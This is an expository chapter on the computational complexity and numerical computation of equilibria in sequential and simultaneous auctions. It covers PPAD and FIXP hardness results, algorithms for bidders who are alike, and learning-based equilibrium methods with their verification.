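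### Equilibria with beliefs

Theorists handle private values by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what bidders believe about one another's values before the auction. A bidder's strategy $\beta_i$ is then a rule that gives a bid for each value she might have. In a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, each bidder's rule is best on average, given her prior and the others' rules:

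$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\beta_i(v_i), \beta_{-i}(v_{-i}); v_i)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(b, \beta_{-i}(v_{-i}); v_i)\big]$$

for every value $v_i$ and every other bid $b$. The averages are over the other bidders' values. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no bidder can raise her average payoff by more than ε.

Ann and Ben are bidding in a first-price auction, and each has a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If Ben bids half his value, Ann wins with a bid of $b$ up to 1/2 whenever his value is below $2b$. If her value is $v$, she earns $2b(v - b)$ on average, which is greatest at $b = v/2$. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so both bidding half their values is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

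A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* extends the idea to several rounds. Like a sequential equilibrium, it includes beliefs, and each bidder's plan must be best from every point of the auction onward, given her beliefs. Bidders start with the prior and update it by Bayes' rule, except after a bid that had no chance of occurring, where the rule doesn't apply and the definition allows any belief. Ben's threat can't be part of such an equilibrium whatever he believes, because carrying it out would lose him 2 against either type of Ann.

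### What a first bid gives away

Suppose Ann and Ben bid for two identical items in two first-price rounds. Each has a value per item, again uniform between 0 and 1, and values a second item as much as the first. The auctioneer announces both bids after the first round.

If both bidders bid half their values in the first round, each can infer that the other's value is twice the other's bid. They then play the second round with complete information, and the bidder with the higher value wins at a price of about the other's value.

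Ann can exploit this. If her value is 0.6 and she bids 0.2 instead of 0.3, Ben will think her value is 0.4. If his own value is higher than that, he will bid only just over 0.4 for the second item, and she can outbid him.

| Ann's first bid | Average profit, round 1 | Average profit, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

So bidding half one's value in the first round isn't part of an equilibrium, although it would be if there were only one round. We can't use backward induction to find the equilibrium strategy either. Ben takes a bid of 0.2 to mean a value of 0.4 only because he expects bidders to bid half their value. If he expected them to bid a quarter, he would take it to mean 0.8 and bid quite differently in the second round. We can't solve the second round without knowing the first-round strategies, and those depend on what bidders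 expect from the second round.

Some auctions avoid this problem. Suppose three bidders want one item each, their values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the auctioneer sells two items in first-price rounds, announcing only the winning bid. In the known equilibrium, everyone bids a third of their value in the first round and half in the second. If the first item sells for 0.3, each remaining bidder can infer that the winner's value was 0.9 and that the other remaining bidder's value is lower. This doesn't change their bids, because the winner has left and two bidders with uniform values each bid half their own value whatever the upper limit is.

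*Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (2026) studies a data-trading game and assumes a condition on the values that makes a player's beliefs depend only on her own value, not on earlier moves. A sequential equilibrium is then easy to approximate to any accuracy.

### PPAD, or finding what must exist

When beliefs are fixed, each round still requires finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which can be hard even when only one item is for sale.

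NP-hardness is an awkward measure of this difficulty because it mostly concerns yes-or-no questions, and every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, Shimizu (2026) describes the relevant tasks as *total search problems*, in which every input has a solution and the challenge is to find it.

*PPAD* is a class of such problems. In its standard example, each point in a huge network has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given a point with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given point has to stop somewhere. Following the arrows eventually leads to it, but a short computer program can describe a network of $2^{100}$ points, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

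The hardest problems in PPAD are called *PPAD-complete*, and one of them is finding a Nash equilibrium, or at least an approximate one, of a general game. All PPAD problems are in PSPACE, so they are no harder than the PSPACE-complete problems that arise in drafts and scheduling games, and are probably easier.

The results are usually about ε-equilibria because an exact equilibrium may involve irrational numbers even when every input is rational. A related class, FIXP, covers exact solutions. Shimizu proved that finding exact equilibria is FIXP-complete in three models of automated bidding in second-price auctions, where budgets or return-on-investment targets link a bidder's spending across items.

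### First-price auctions for one item

The table lists the main results for first-price auctions of a single item, where bidders choose from a finite list of bids and never bid above their values. In a *pure* equilibrium, no bidder randomises.

| Date | Beliefs about values | Possible values | Ties | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Independent; bidders may disagree | Continuous | Equal chances | PPAD-complete |
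| 2023 | Independent; everyone agrees | Continuous | Special rule for two or three bidders | PPAD-complete |
| 2025 | Correlated; everyone agrees | Finite list | Equal chances | NP-hard to tell if a pure one exists |
| October 2026 | Correlated; everyone agrees | Finite list | Equal chances | PPAD-complete if bidders may randomise |
| July 2026 | Independent, with one distribution for all; everyone agrees | Continuous | Equal chances | Fast algorithm |

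This line of work began with *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which allows *subjective* priors, so Ann may think Cal's value is probably high while Ben thinks it is probably low. Approximating an equilibrium is then PPAD-complete even if ε is a small constant, and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete. The hard examples need many bidders but only a few possible bids. A polynomial-time algorithm exists if the numbers of bidders and bids are both fixed and the priors are piecewise polynomial.

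Hardness proofs are much easier when bidders can have different, subjective priors. In these proofs, bidders represent the parts of a circuit, and a bidder who represents a logic gate's output should react only to the bidders who represent its inputs. With subjective priors, we can let her believe that all the other bidders have value 0.

But few economists assume that bidders disagree in this way. John Harsanyi, who introduced games with private information in 1967, argued that people's beliefs should differ only because their information differs. In *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out that this leads to a single shared prior in which values may be correlated. For example, an oil company that finds signs of oil will expect its rivals to have found them too.

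In *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, Chen and Peng (2023) had already proved a hardness result for shared priors, but only by letting the input specify who gets the item when two or three bidders tie. The proof in the 2025 paper needed no such rule. When values and bids come from finite lists, a pure equilibrium may not exist even for two bidders with independent values, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard when values are correlated.

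The proof separates the gates by correlating the bidders' values. In each combination of values that can occur, only the few bidders who form one gate have positive values. A bidder who is the output of one gate and an input to the next still cares about both, so the proof arranges the gates in layers and makes each layer far less likely to matter than the one before. Her bid then depends almost entirely on the earlier gate.

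An equilibrium always exists in this setting if bidders may randomise. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* that even approximating one to within some constant ε is PPAD-complete. This remains true when the only possible bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5.

The circuits in PPAD proofs can contain loops, so their gates can't be put in layers. Instead, each bidder represents a number between 0 and 1, the probability that she makes the higher of two bids. An auction affects everyone who takes part in it, so a gate that takes a bidder's number as input also gives her a reason to change it. Chen and colleagues therefore use two bidders for each number. The first receives the output of a gate, and the second copies the first and serves as an input to further gates. The auctions that do the copying leave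 the first bidder indifferent between her bids, so they don't disturb her. They are also far more likely to take place than the auctions of the further gates, so those gates hardly disturb the copy.

Nobody has settled the most basic case, in which bidders' values are independent and drawn from different distributions, everyone agrees on the priors, and tied bidders are equally likely to win. Chen and Peng's algorithm for this case is fast for any fixed ε, but its running time may grow exponentially as ε shrinks.

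### A fast algorithm for bidders who are alike

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm for the case where all bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The algorithm searches for an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same bidding rule and higher values lead to higher bids. The rule consists of a few switching points, the values at which a bidder moves from one bid to the next.

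The algorithm starts with an estimate of how much a bidder with the highest possible value earns, computes the switching points from the top down, and uses the result to improve the estimate. Suppose two bidders have uniform values between 0 and 1 and the only possible bids are 0 and 1/4. Let $s$ be the value at which a bidder switches from 0 to 1/4. A bidder with a value of 1 bids 1/4 and wins with probability $(1 + s)/2$, because she beats an opponent whose value is below $s$ and wins half of her ties with an opponent whose value is above $s$.

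If the first guess is that she earns 0.6, then $\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot (1 + s)/2$ has to equal 0.6, so $s$ is 0.6. A bidder whose value is 0.6 must be indifferent between the two bids, which requires the rivals who bid 0 to be those with values from 1/3 to 0.6. Bidders with values below 1/3 are then left without a bid, so the guess was too high. With a guess of 0.5, $s$ is 1/3 and the rivals who bid 0 are those with values from 0 to 1/3, so the rule is an equilibrium.

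Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that the switching points change continuously with the guess, so repeatedly halving the range of guesses leads to an equilibrium. The running time grows polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy. Economists have long had a formula for the equilibrium when bidders may bid any amount. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues turned that formula into an exact polynomial-time algorithm for distributions made up of polynomial pieces.

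### Several second-price auctions at once

Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction for one item, but not when several such auctions run simultaneously and the items are substitutes. Cai and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, studied this simultaneous format with independent priors. In their model, each bidder has a finite number of possible valuations and can bid any amount on an item up to her value for it.

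They proved that finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is hard for *PP*, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the assignments make a Boolean formula true. The result holds even if only one possible valuation of one bidder is not additive. If that valuation is unit-demand, the proof needs ties to go to that bidder, but if it is submodular, any tie-breaking rule works.

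The additive bidders bid close to their values, so the hard part is finding the remaining bidder's best bids. In the submodular version, each of $n$ items has a price near 1 or near 3, with equal probability. She should buy exactly the cheap ones, so she is equally likely to end up with any of $2^n$ sets. Her best bid for one additional item depends on the average value it adds to those sets. Cai and Papadimitriou chose her valuation so that this item adds slightly less to a set that corresponds to a satisfying assignment of a formula. To find her best bid, she would have to know whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

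So even checking whether a bid is a best response is PP-hard. A bidder could estimate the average by sampling some of the sets, but Cai and Papadimitriou used another construction to show that finding an ε-equilibrium is still NP-hard for some constant ε. They also knew of no proof that these auctions always have an exact equilibrium.

### Computing equilibria over several rounds

The hard examples need many bidders or many items, so researchers can still hope to solve small auctions numerically. Vinzenz Thoma, Vitor Bosshard and Sven Seuken did this for sequential auctions in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*.

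Their method restores backward induction by adding beliefs to the position, which then consists of the round, the items each bidder has won, and what everyone now believes about the remaining bidders' values. Histories that agree on all three count as the same position. To keep the number of positions finite, the method divides each bidder's possible values into intervals, usually 100, and assigns the same bid to every value in an interval. After a bid that no one would make in equilibrium, it assigns one of the beliefs already on its list, which perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows.

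The program then works backward from the last round and looks for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium at each position by *best-response iteration*. It computes one bidder's best bids against the others' current strategies, moves her strategy part of the way toward those bids, does the same for the other bidders, and repeats the process.

This process may never converge. Even if it does, it finds only an equilibrium of the simplified auction, so a second procedure bounds how much a bidder could gain by deviating in the original one. Thoma and colleagues proved that the gain from any change of plan is at most the sum, over the rounds, of the largest gain from changing the bid in that round alone. They also proved that checking the endpoints of each interval of values is enough. This reduces infinitely many possible deviations to a finite list of best-response problems.

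They tested the program on auctions with known equilibria, in which each bidder wants one item and values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the computed and correct bids, in the round where that difference was largest. A core-hour is one hour of work by one processor core.

| Items | Bidders | Error, first-price | Core-hours | Error, second-price | Core-hours |
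|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.010 | 22 | 0.008 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.012 | 110 | 0.012 | 76 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.012 | 176 | 0.014 | 154 |

They also solved an auction whose equilibrium had no known formula. Fay wants only item A, Gus wants only item B, and Hal wants only the pair. Fay's and Gus's values are uniform between 0 and 1, and Hal's is uniform between 0 and 2. The auctioneer sells A and then B in second-price rounds. In the computed equilibrium, when Hal values the pair below about 1.1, he bids less than that value for A because he may win A and then lose B. Above 1.1, he bids the full value. Using the verification procedure, they found that no bidder could gain more than about 0.00015 by deviating.

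Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, represented each bidder's strategy with a neural network and trained the networks by having them play one another many times, adjusting their bids toward those that earned more. They started from sequential auctions and elimination contests with known equilibria, then dropped the assumptions that made those equilibria easy to derive. They found approximate equilibria with correlated values and with risk-averse bidders, and equilibria in which identical bidders follow different strategies.

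They check a result by simulating deviations on a grid of possible values and bids. If the strategies don't change too abruptly, the error of this check shrinks as the grid becomes finer and the number of simulations grows. The auctions must still be small, with few rounds and simple bids. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat, 2024) uses similar methods, including for a two-round auction. It compares the results with known formulas instead of bounding the gain from deviating.

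### Learning to bid for spectrum

d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied learning to ascending clock auctions for radio spectrum. They wanted to know how the auctioneer should handle bidders who try to drop licences at the same time.

In the model, two bidders compete for one full licence and four partial ones, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. Each bidder is asking for three partial licences, but the full licence has become cheaper per unit of bandwidth than the partial ones. A bidder who drops two partial licences may ask for the full one instead. But the auctioneer lets bidders drop only two licences in total, because she doesn't want to leave any unsold. Under one rule, she picks a bidder at random and lets that bidder drop both. Under the other, she randomly picks requests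 to drop a single licence, one by one, so each bidder will probably drop one licence, which isn't enough for either to switch.

Each bidder had between one and seven possible valuations, and the resulting games had between 10 and 700 *information states*, the situations that a bidder can tell apart. d'Eon and colleagues used two learning algorithms, a neural network method and counterfactual regret minimisation. The latter tracks how much better each alternative action would have done in every information state, and chooses the actions with the best record more often. They then removed the randomness from the learned strategies and searched the whole game for each bidder's best deviation. Of 1,000 runs, 904 ended in an exact equilibrium, where the bidders' possible gains from deviating add up to zero. They discarded 24 runs because the total was above 0.1. When bidders with seven possible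 valuations instead asked for whatever was most profitable at current prices, the total was between 0.18 and 3.10.

When bidders had at least three possible valuations, picking requests one by one could lead to longer auctions, more revenue and less welfare, because bidders avoided trying to switch at the same time. In simulations where bidders ignored strategy, it led to less revenue instead. When each bidder had only one possible valuation, which amounts to complete information, the two rules usually gave the same results.

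### What a small gain from deviating proves

A bound that covers every possible deviation limits how much any bidder in the model can gain by changing her plan alone, but the bids may still be far from those of an exact equilibrium. For example, suppose both bidders in the one-round uniform auction bid 40% of their values instead of the equilibrium 50%. Neither could gain more than 0.017 on average by changing her bid, whatever her value, but the seller's revenue is a fifth lower than in the exact equilibrium.

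A small gain also does not rule out other equilibria. Hal's auction has another that can be worked out by hand. If the pair is worth 1.2 to Hal, winning A is worth 0.7 to him, because he is then certain to win B at an average price of 0.5. If Fay bids her value for A, his best bid is therefore 0.7, and he loses A whenever her value is higher. In the computed equilibrium, he bids 1.2 and always wins A. Both can be equilibria. If Hal never bids between 0.6 and 1.1, Fay loses nothing by bidding at most 0.6, even when A is worth 0.9 to her. If she never bids above 0.6, Hal loses nothing by bidding 1.2.

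d'Eon and colleagues looked for several equilibria by starting their algorithms from different random points. In some games the outcomes varied so much that a single run would have led to a different conclusion about the rules. They recommend reporting the whole range, since how often an algorithm finds an equilibrium depends on the algorithm and doesn't show how likely real bidders are to play it.

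A test's result also depends on which deviations it covers. In games too large to search completely, researchers can train a new bidder to exploit the learned strategies. If it gains a lot, the strategies are not an equilibrium, but if it gains little, it may have missed a better deviation. A theorem by Thoma and colleagues covers all deviations, but their program estimates the quantities in it by numerical search and random sampling.

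A test that measures only a bidder's average gain from the start of the auction can also miss empty threats. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a bidder may learn to threaten that it will keep bidding until prices are ruinous if a rival doesn't cooperate. If the rival always cooperates, the bidder never has to carry out the threat, and the measured gain is zero. Thoma and colleagues avoid this by testing every position on their list, including those that play doesn't reach.

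Results for small auctions may not carry over to larger ones. d'Eon and colleagues added a third bidder and a fifth partial licence to their auction, and made prices rise faster to keep the game manageable. The games then had between 8,000 and 40,000 information states. Regret minimisation still seemed to work, but an hour of computing was enough to check only 46 of its 100 runs. Of those, 36 were exact equilibria, and the total that bidders could gain by changing strategy was never above 0.03. That total was above 3 in almost all the neural network runs they could check. The comparison between the two rules also changed. With three bidders, letting one bidder at a time drop licences led to longer auctions, more revenue and more welfare.
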